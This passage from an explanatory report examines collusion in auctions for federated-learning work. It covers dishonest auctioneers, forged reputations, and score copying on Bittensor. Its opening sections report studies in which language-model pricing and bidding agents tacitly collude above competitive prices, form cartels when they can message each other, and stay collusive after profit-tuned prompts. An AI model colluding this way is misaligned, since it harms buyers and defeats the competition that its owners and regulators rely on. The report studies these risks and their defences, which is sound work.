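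In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found similar behaviour. Prices averaged $1.79, between the competitive price of $1.47 and the $1.92 that would maximise joint profit. The researchers did not repeat the auction experiment.

Most of the 2026 work also concerns shop prices, not auctions. It gives some idea of what makes high prices last:

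- The number of sellers matters, though not in a straight line. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices 22% above the competitive level with two patient language models, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.
- Mixing software can help. In the same study, setting Q-learning programs against language models prevented sustained coordination. But when Fish and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4 different instructions, both still priced above the competitive level.
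- Tuning the instructions for profit can make matters worse. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), instructions rewritten automatically to raise profit led to steadier tacit collusion. An owner could do this without meaning to collude.

Replacing a colluding seller may not bring prices down either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small trial with GPT-6-Luna in five markets with two sellers each. In three of them, prices settled in a band around the joint-profit level, and they stayed there in all 30 further periods when the sellers kept their memories. When the researchers replaced one seller with a fresh copy, prices were in that band in only 9 of 30 periods. But prices rose, because the fresh copies opened near the price ceiling they had been shown, so a buyer would have paid more after the replacement. Prices in the two markets that never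 settled were also above the joint-profit level.

In some of the most dramatic auction results, the bidders could message one another, which makes their behavior closer to a bidding ring than to tacit collusion. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models bought and sold in a simulated metals market, and the sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to one another. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, and pressure for more profit increased it. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum report on games with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel, cartels formed even though the instructions only explained how to send messages.

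Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports the experiment most like hiring workers who don't exchange messages. A platform posts a payout in a repeated auction, and each language model decides when to accept. Prices stayed above the competitive level with few bidders and returned to it with more. Publishers that adjust their offers when workers hold out may face the same problem, while a single fixed price would give the models no reason to wait.

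### Publishers that bid low together

Buyers can collude too. If several publishers compete for the same workers, they all save money when everyone bids low. *Competitive-Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang and Yu, 2023) describes MARL-AFL, bidding software for publishers that is meant to prevent this. Workers are auctioned one at a time, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each publisher's program takes as input the publisher's remaining budget, the worker's estimated value and the number of auctions left.

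Tang and Yu didn't want the strongest publisher to take everything, so the programs share their rewards during training. In each auction, the total reward is the worker's value to the winner. Publisher i, whose bid is bᵢ, gets this share of it:

share = exp(bᵢ / τ) ÷ Σ exp(bⱼ / τ), where the sum covers all the publishers

The parameter τ controls how evenly the publishers share the reward, and Tang and Yu set it to 4. If three publishers bid 8, 6 and 4 for a worker worth 10 to the winner, their rewards are about 5.1, 3.1 and 1.9. The two losers together get about half the reward without spending any of their budgets. Tang and Yu acknowledge that this cooperation might lead the programs to lower their bids together.

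Their remedy is a second program for each publisher, the bar agent, which learns a floor for that publisher's bids. If the bid is above the floor, the bidding program gets its share of the reward and the bar agent gets a reward equal to the price paid. Otherwise, both get zero. Tang and Yu intend the two programs to train against each other, with the bar agent pushing bids up and the bidding program keeping spending down.

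The formula gives the bar agent little reason to raise the floor. The floor doesn't change the price in that auction or anyone's later budget, so for any given bid a lower floor is at least as good for the bar agent as a higher one. A floor of zero earns it the full price whenever the bid is positive. A high floor could help only indirectly, by leading the bidding program to bid more in later training, but the bar agent's inputs don't include how the bidding program tends to bid.

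Tang and Yu compared MARL-AFL with six other bidding methods. In each simulated market, five publishers used the same method to compete for workers. The table compares MARL-AFL with the best of the other methods on each measure.

| Images used for training | Total value of the workers to publishers | Total payments by publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | +3.7% | +1.1% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | +10.2% | −3.1% |
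| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | +19.7% | +6.0% |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | +16.1% | −1.5% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | +20.3% | +5.0% |
| Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) | +3.0% | +3.7% |

The trained models were also 3.4% more accurate on average. But Tang and Yu didn't test MARL-AFL without the floor or measure whether any publishers colluded. The gains could come entirely from the shared reward, and payments rose by only 1.9% on average, so there is no evidence that the floor prevents low bidding.

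The auction also doesn't enforce the floor. The floor is private to each publisher's software, which uses it only to calculate rewards during training, so the auctioneer accepts bids below it. A publisher that runs its own software can leave the floor out. A minimum price set by the worker and enforced by the auctioneer would apply to every publisher, whatever software it used. It would limit low bidding but not end it, since Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs still coordinated above a minimum price of 0.20 in first-price auctions.

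The shared reward has a similar problem. Rival companies would have to agree to train their software on their combined results, and a competition authority might see that as an agreement to collude, so the collusion would no longer be tacit.

### When the workers use the software

The best-supported finding about auctions in which workers bid is that simple programs can keep pay-as-bid prices high. Tai tested this directly, and Banchio and Skrzypacz's result implies it when the prices are reversed. But both experiments involve one job and two or three identical bidders, whereas publishers usually hire several workers with different costs and reputations. No published experiment seems to test learning programs under the proportional-share rule or any other payment rule designed for federated learning.

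Differences in bidders' costs could matter a great deal, and Banchio and Skrzypacz call this asymmetry the most interesting open question. In the $15 task, a program bidding for D would learn that winning loses money and that every losing bid earns zero. It would therefore have no reason to prefer an honest $4 to the $5.30 that a ring would want D to bid. That indifference alone could lead the publisher to pay as much as it would to a ring.

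If bidding software also chose how hard to train, workers might gradually reduce their effort together without any agreement, because each reduction benefits the worker that makes it. The 2022 rule for payment after the work does not punish this joint slacking.

Researchers have so far built little software to help workers bid. Tang and colleagues found only four studies that help workers decide what to offer, each dealing with a single concern, such as saving energy. But any machine owner can ask a general-purpose language model to maximise the owner's profit without such research, and the wording of that request may affect what the publisher pays.

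## Dishonest task publishers and auctioneers

The proofs of truthfulness assume that the auctioneer follows its own rules. But the auctioneer is often the task publisher, who pays the winning bidders and sees every sealed bid before announcing a result.

In the $15 task, A, B and C win, D's ratio of 5 sets the price, and the publisher pays $11.50. If the publisher adds a fake worker with a reputation of 1.0 and a bid of $4.55, that worker ranks between C and D. It narrowly fails the budget test, because 15 ÷ 3.3 is a little under $4.55, so it becomes the first loser and sets the price.

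| Worker | Payment in the honest auction | Payment with the invented worker |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | $4.55 |
| B | $4.00 | $3.64 |
| C | $2.50 | $2.28 |
| Total | $11.50 | $10.47 |

No winner can tell that the $4.55 bid was fake, because each still earns a profit and a real rival could have caused the same price. D would have lost anyway. Even if all five workers compared their bids, they would learn only that somebody else had bid $4.55.

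The publisher does more damage by inventing two workers. The first has a reputation of 0.5, bids $0.01 and wins, so the publisher pays itself. The second has a reputation of 1.0, bids $4.01 and loses. The price falls to $4.01 per unit, the real winners get $9.22 in total, and C is left with half a cent of profit.

Workers who expect this have no reason to bid honestly. If the publisher always invents a loser just above the last winner, C's pay rises with C's own bid, as in a pay-as-bid auction. Asking for $2.25 instead of $2.00 then earns C about 25 cents more. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, an experimental study from 2021, similarly predicts that bidders in sales auctions who expect to be overcharged will bid as if the auction were first-price.

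Sellers do cheat this way. In *Credible Mechanisms*, Akbarpour and Li (2018) recount how a Connecticut auctioneer confessed to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot in second-price sales, even when the next-highest bid was much lower. They also quote a trade newsletter's report that some online advertising auctioneers raised the minimum price after the bids had come in.

### Which auctions an auctioneer has reason to run honestly

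Akbarpour and Li model an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately. The auctioneer can break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees could also have happened if the auctioneer had followed them. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by cheating in any such way.

They proved two results for a seller who wants the highest average revenue from one object, when the bidders' values are private and only the winner pays:

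- Among sealed-bid auctions, only the first-price auction (with a minimum price) is credible.
- Among auctions in which honest bidding is always best, only the ascending auction (with a well-chosen minimum price) is credible.

Truthful payments depend on the other bids, and an auctioneer who has seen those bids can misstate them to the winner. No auction of this kind can therefore be sealed, truthful and credible at once. The standard design for federated learning, which uses sealed bids and critical prices, has this weakness.

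A clock auction avoids the problem because the auctioneer doesn't know how low a price the last worker will accept. Suppose a publisher values one job at $100 and believes that each worker's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Its best clock auction starts at $50 and lowers the price until one worker remains. If the second-last worker leaves at $30, the publisher can stop there and gain $70. Or it can pretend that a rival is still bidding and lower the price to $25. The last worker's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $30, so there is a one in six chance that this worker leaves too. The average gain from cheating is therefore 5/6 × $75 = $62.50, which is less than the $70 from stopping honestly.

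A publisher that starts the clock too high would gain by cheating. If the clock starts at $100 and the second-last worker leaves at $80, the publisher gains $20 by stopping there, but an average of $31.25 by running the clock down to $50.

The theorem covers one object, so it doesn't directly apply to a publisher that hires several workers within a budget. A clock auction also requires many messages. That hardly matters for an auction held once before a long training job, but it would be inconvenient for a design like FMore, which holds an auction in every training round.

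Pay-as-bid is credible because a winner knows exactly what it should receive. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) objects that this depends on bidders keeping a promise to refuse any other price, which they may not do. In a sale, a winner who bid less than the object is worth to it would still accept a somewhat higher price, so the seller can ask for more. In a purchase, the publisher could tell a worker that bid $52 for work costing $40 that the budget now allows only $45, and the worker would probably accept.

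A platform between the publisher and the workers can also profit by misreporting one side's price to the other. In Akbarpour and Li's example, a middleman who earns a 10% commission quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for and keeps the difference. A training platform could do the same by quoting workers less than the publisher offered.

### Ledgers, sealed commitments and auditors

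If all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer would have nothing to misreport. A public ledger such as a blockchain comes close to this.

A ledger helps most against an auctioneer who hides a bid. Suppose a platform processes the bids for the $15 task, and A pays it to drop D's bid. The payments are the same as when D joined the ring, so A gains $1.52 and the publisher pays $15, but D no longer has to agree. On a ledger, D would notice that its bid was missing.

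A ledger is much less useful against invented workers, because it records that an account bid $4.55 but not whether the account belongs to a real worker. Open bids also expose what each worker charges, which may be sensitive, and let the members of a ring check that D kept its promise. Akbarpour and Li note that real auctioneers often keep bids private partly to prevent collusion.

Commitments are meant to give the benefit of publication without showing bids too early. Each worker publishes a scrambled version of its bid that nobody can read and the worker can't later change. Once all the scrambled bids are in, the workers reveal the real ones. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, explain why this isn't enough. The auction also needs a rule for bids that nobody reveals. If it waits for them, anyone can block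 it by committing to a bid and never revealing it. If it restarts, the auctioneer has already learned the other bids. If it ignores them, the auctioneer can commit to many fake bids and reveal only the useful ones.

In the original auction for three of the five workers, for example, the publisher could commit to fake bids of $35, $45 and $55. After seeing the real bids, it reveals the fake $45 bid, and the three winners get $45 each instead of $50, saving the publisher $15. It has to hide the $35 bid, which would otherwise push out C.

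Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining anyone who commits to a bid and doesn't reveal it, and giving the fine to the winner. A fine above $15 would remove the gain here, but the fine has to be large enough on average over all the bids that might come in. They prove that such a fine exists for the sale of one item if bidders' values have a thin upper tail, meaning that very high values are rare. With somewhat heavier tails, a suitable fine can bring the auctioneer's gain from cheating as close to zero as desired. For some distributions with very heavy tails, no fine works, even with one bidder. Every bidder must also be able to pay the fine, so a publisher would probably have to ask phone owners for deposits.

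A fake bid is much less harmful if the publisher sets it before seeing any others. In the $15 task, an invented worker with a reputation of 1.0 and a one-cent bid cuts the total payment to real workers to $10.45. The publisher would have paid the same if it had openly announced a budget of $10.45. Honest bidding remains the workers' best choice in both cases.

Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024), in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, make a similar argument about blockchains, where users bid for space in the next block and a miner decides whose entries go in. In their preferred auction, the bids stay encrypted while the miner chooses among them, and the winners pay a price set by a losing bid. The miner can still add its own bid without seeing the others, which amounts to setting a minimum price. They suggest letting the miner set that price openly.

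They also describe a threat that checking the bids would not detect. Ethereum, a large blockchain, charges users a price that depends on past demand and destroys the money, so the miner gains nothing by faking bids. But the miner can announce elsewhere that it will leave out anyone who doesn't pay it a private entry fee, and it loses nothing if everyone ignores the threat. A blockchain-based auction for training also depends on someone who decides which bids to include, and who could charge workers for including theirs.

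Miners can also make deals with individual users. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices*, the rules fix a price of $10, but the only buyer values the item at $5. The buyer bids $10 and the seller secretly returns $6, so the buyer pays $4 and both gain. But a buyer who values the item at $20 can pretend to value it at $5 and get the same deal. Secret deals between strangers are therefore harder to sustain than the usual definitions of collusion assume, though they are easy when the bidder and the processor are the same company.

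Ganesh and colleagues proved that no useful auction can at once be simple for users and the miner, safe from private entry fees, and safe from a miner who fully shares profits with a user. Their encrypted auction isn't safe from such a miner, and Ethereum's fixed price lacks protection against entry fees.

An outside auditor can check that every bidder exists, which cryptography can't do. For five hospitals under contract, this takes a few telephone calls. On an open network it may be impossible, because nothing stops an auctioneer from opening thousands of accounts. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that such fake accounts also defeat protocols that rely on an honest majority of participants. A could also pay an auditor who sees the bids. Posted prices avoid most of these problems, because the publisher gains nothing by faking a bid.

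### Forged reputations

A publisher that invents a worker with a reputation of 1.0 needs a record to support that score. It can enter any number if it keeps its own records, but if publishers share their ratings, it has to forge a record that looks like real work.

*Collusion-Resistant and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) describes how a publisher could inflate a real partner's reputation. The worker secretly sends the publisher its private data. The publisher designs a task that suits those data, and the worker does it almost perfectly and gets a high rating. They repeat this until the worker's reputation is good enough to win jobs from other publishers. Each rating looks legitimate because the worker did well on the task.

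The paper's defence is called BRCM, for bidirectional reputation calculation method. It relies on a trusted authority that stores all the ratings:

1. The authority compares each publisher's rating of a worker with the average rating from the other publishers. If the gap exceeds a set limit, the worker becomes a suspect.
2. A publisher that has rated suspects this way gets a reliability score, α₁ × S + α₂ × (1 − F). S is 1 minus the average rating it gave the suspects. F is the share of its dealings that went to a suspect, averaged over the suspects. The two weights add up to 1.
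3. Ratings from unreliable publishers count for less in a worker's final reputation.
4. Each worker also gets a "reputation reliability", the average reliability of the publishers that rated it.
5. A publisher that is hiring sets a minimum for both figures and rejects workers below either one.

If a publisher works only with five partners, gives each an equal share of its tasks, and rates them 0.9, then S is 0.1 and F is 0.2. With equal weights, its reliability is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. F seems badly designed because it averages the suspects' shares instead of adding them up. A publisher that deals only with its partners therefore keeps 80% of the marks for this part if it has five partners, and 95% if it has 20. The score also misses the opposite fraud, because a publisher that gives good workers unfairly low ratings does well on S.

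The main test had 50 workers: 30 with good data, 15 with poor data, and 5 with poor data who also colluded. Two of the ten publishers were dishonest. After each publisher had run one task, the colluding workers had a reputation of 0.49 under BRCM, compared with 0.75 under the older method, which treats every publisher as trustworthy. The colluding workers' reputation reliability was 0.57, while honest workers with poor data scored 0.8 in a related test.

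The 0.49 depends on the experimenters' choice to give the dishonest publishers' ratings a weight of 0.2 in advance, as if the system had already identified those publishers as dishonest. The colluders still ended up slightly above the honest workers with poor data, because the false praise helped them even at that small weight.

Rejecting the colluders improved the trained models. On MNIST, the paper reports accuracy 6.31% higher than the best earlier method. For scale, accuracy was 94.69% without any poor workers and 84.36% with 30 of them. A minimum reputation of 0.4 let every colluder in, and only a minimum reputation reliability of 0.59 or more kept them out. Real publishers would have to choose these thresholds without knowing who was colluding.

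A further test varied the number of dishonest publishers from none to five out of ten. With five, the colluders' reputation reliability fell to 0.39. This suggests that the method works better as collusion spreads, but only if the authority can still spot the dishonest publishers, which gets harder as their number grows. Suppose honest publishers rate a bad worker 0.4 and dishonest ones rate it 0.9. If two of the ten are dishonest, each of their ratings is 0.44 above the average of the others. If five are dishonest, the gap shrinks to 0.28. If eight are, it is 0.11, and the two honest publishers' ratings are the furthest from the average of the others. The test did not include a dishonest majority.

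The paper also added BRCM to FMore and tested it with bidders who lied about their data, which FMore's own tests never included. Of 20 workers, five had fewer than 1,000 samples from three categories but claimed 3,000 from all ten. Plain FMore selected them, and its model got worse. An ordinary reputation record excluded them unless a dishonest publisher also praised them. Only the version with BRCM worked against both the lying workers and the dishonest publisher.

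BRCM deals with false ratings but doesn't stop workers from agreeing on their bids. D could still bid $5.30 to help A, even with a genuine reputation of 0.8. The method gives some protection against invented workers, because a single one needs a reputation above 0.7 to lower the price in the $15 task. But two invented workers with reputations of 0.49 would be enough. If one bids a cent and wins while the other bids $2.25 and loses, the real winners get about $10.56 instead of $11.50.

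The method also depends on a trusted authority. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't suit settings without one and suggests replacing the authority with a blockchain.

### Copied scores and favouritism on Bittensor

Bittensor, the network on which Lidin and colleagues trained their models, offers some evidence about how scorers behave when money is at stake. It consists of many subnets, each with its own task. In each subnet, validators score the workers, and the network pays workers according to a median of those scores, weighted by each validator's stake (the tokens it holds or that others have entrusted to it). Validators earn more when their scores are close to the median.

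The network's founding paper, *BitTensor* (2020), describes a "cabal" of participants who score one another highly regardless of quality. Its defence against such a cabal assumes that honest participants hold more stake than the cabal does.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, checked how easily a group could violate that assumption, using records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of it. Since one person can own several wallets, the number of people needed for a majority may be even smaller.

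Pay was also more closely correlated with stake than with performance. Among workers, its correlation with stake was typically 0.5 to 0.8, while its correlation with quality scores was 0.1 to 0.3. This evidence shows that a few holders could have colluded, but doesn't prove that anybody did. The data end the day before Bittensor introduced a major change to its token system, so the situation may be different now.

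The best-documented abuse is copying. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by the network's developer Opentensor, reports that some validators copied other validators' scores instead of doing any evaluation, and earned as much as honest ones or more.

A copier can earn more than an honest validator because honest validators disagree a little. Suppose three validators with equal stakes divide their marks between two workers as 50/50, 60/40 and 70/30. The median is 60/40. The network ignores any part of a score above the median, so the first and third validators get credit for only 90% of their marks. A copier that submits 60/40 gets full credit without testing either worker. Honest disagreement is likely in a training network. In the first of Lidin and colleagues' runs, for example, validators could test only five workers per round.

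Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* argues that the scores must be public so that everyone can see that payments are fair, but admits that this lets validators copy them. The remedy, as with sealed bids, is to hide the scores for a while, so that copiers have only old scores to work from.

Opentensor simulated this remedy on past data from 30 subnets, with a hypothetical copier that held 5% of the stake. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay, ranging from 1.2 to almost 23 hours, pushed the copier's earnings per token below those of the median validator. In the other ten, no delay tested was enough. In none of the 30 did any delay tested make copying less profitable than entrusting the tokens to an honest validator.

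Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, still says that many large copiers historically earned more than any single honest validator. It presents hidden scores as a way to make copying impossible, a stronger claim than the simulation supports. It also notes that if the ranking of workers hardly changes, old scores are as useful to copiers as new ones, so hiding the new ones achieves nothing.

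Opentensor also proposed occasional tests with known answers to deter collusion among validators, workers and subnet owners. If one round in a hundred is a test, the penalty for failing has to be about a hundred times what a cheat gains per round. In 2024 this was an idea for future work.

Favouritism is harder to document. There seems to be no first-hand account of a named validator caught giving high scores to its own workers. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, edited in March 2026, tells subnet owners not to collude with particular workers or compete unfairly in their own subnets. This suggests that people on the network worry about the problem, but the draft names no cases.

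According to Bittensor's *Miner Burn*, the network withholds a worker's reward if validators' scores would send it to an account that belongs to the subnet's owner. An owner could presumably get around this rule by using an account that nobody connects to them.

Validators also use this rule as a punishment. If enough of them give all their marks to the owner's account, the subnet's workers get nothing. The remaining validators have to go along or lose income for departing from the median. The draft code describes this as a way to police bad subnets, but it relies on concentrated voting power, which would also let a colluding group cut off the pay of an honest subnet's workers.

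In April 2026, Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in a dispute over who controls the network's payments. It accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending payments to its subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied having the power to do so. The two sides' statements don't settle the matter, and the dispute wasn't about how validators scored work.
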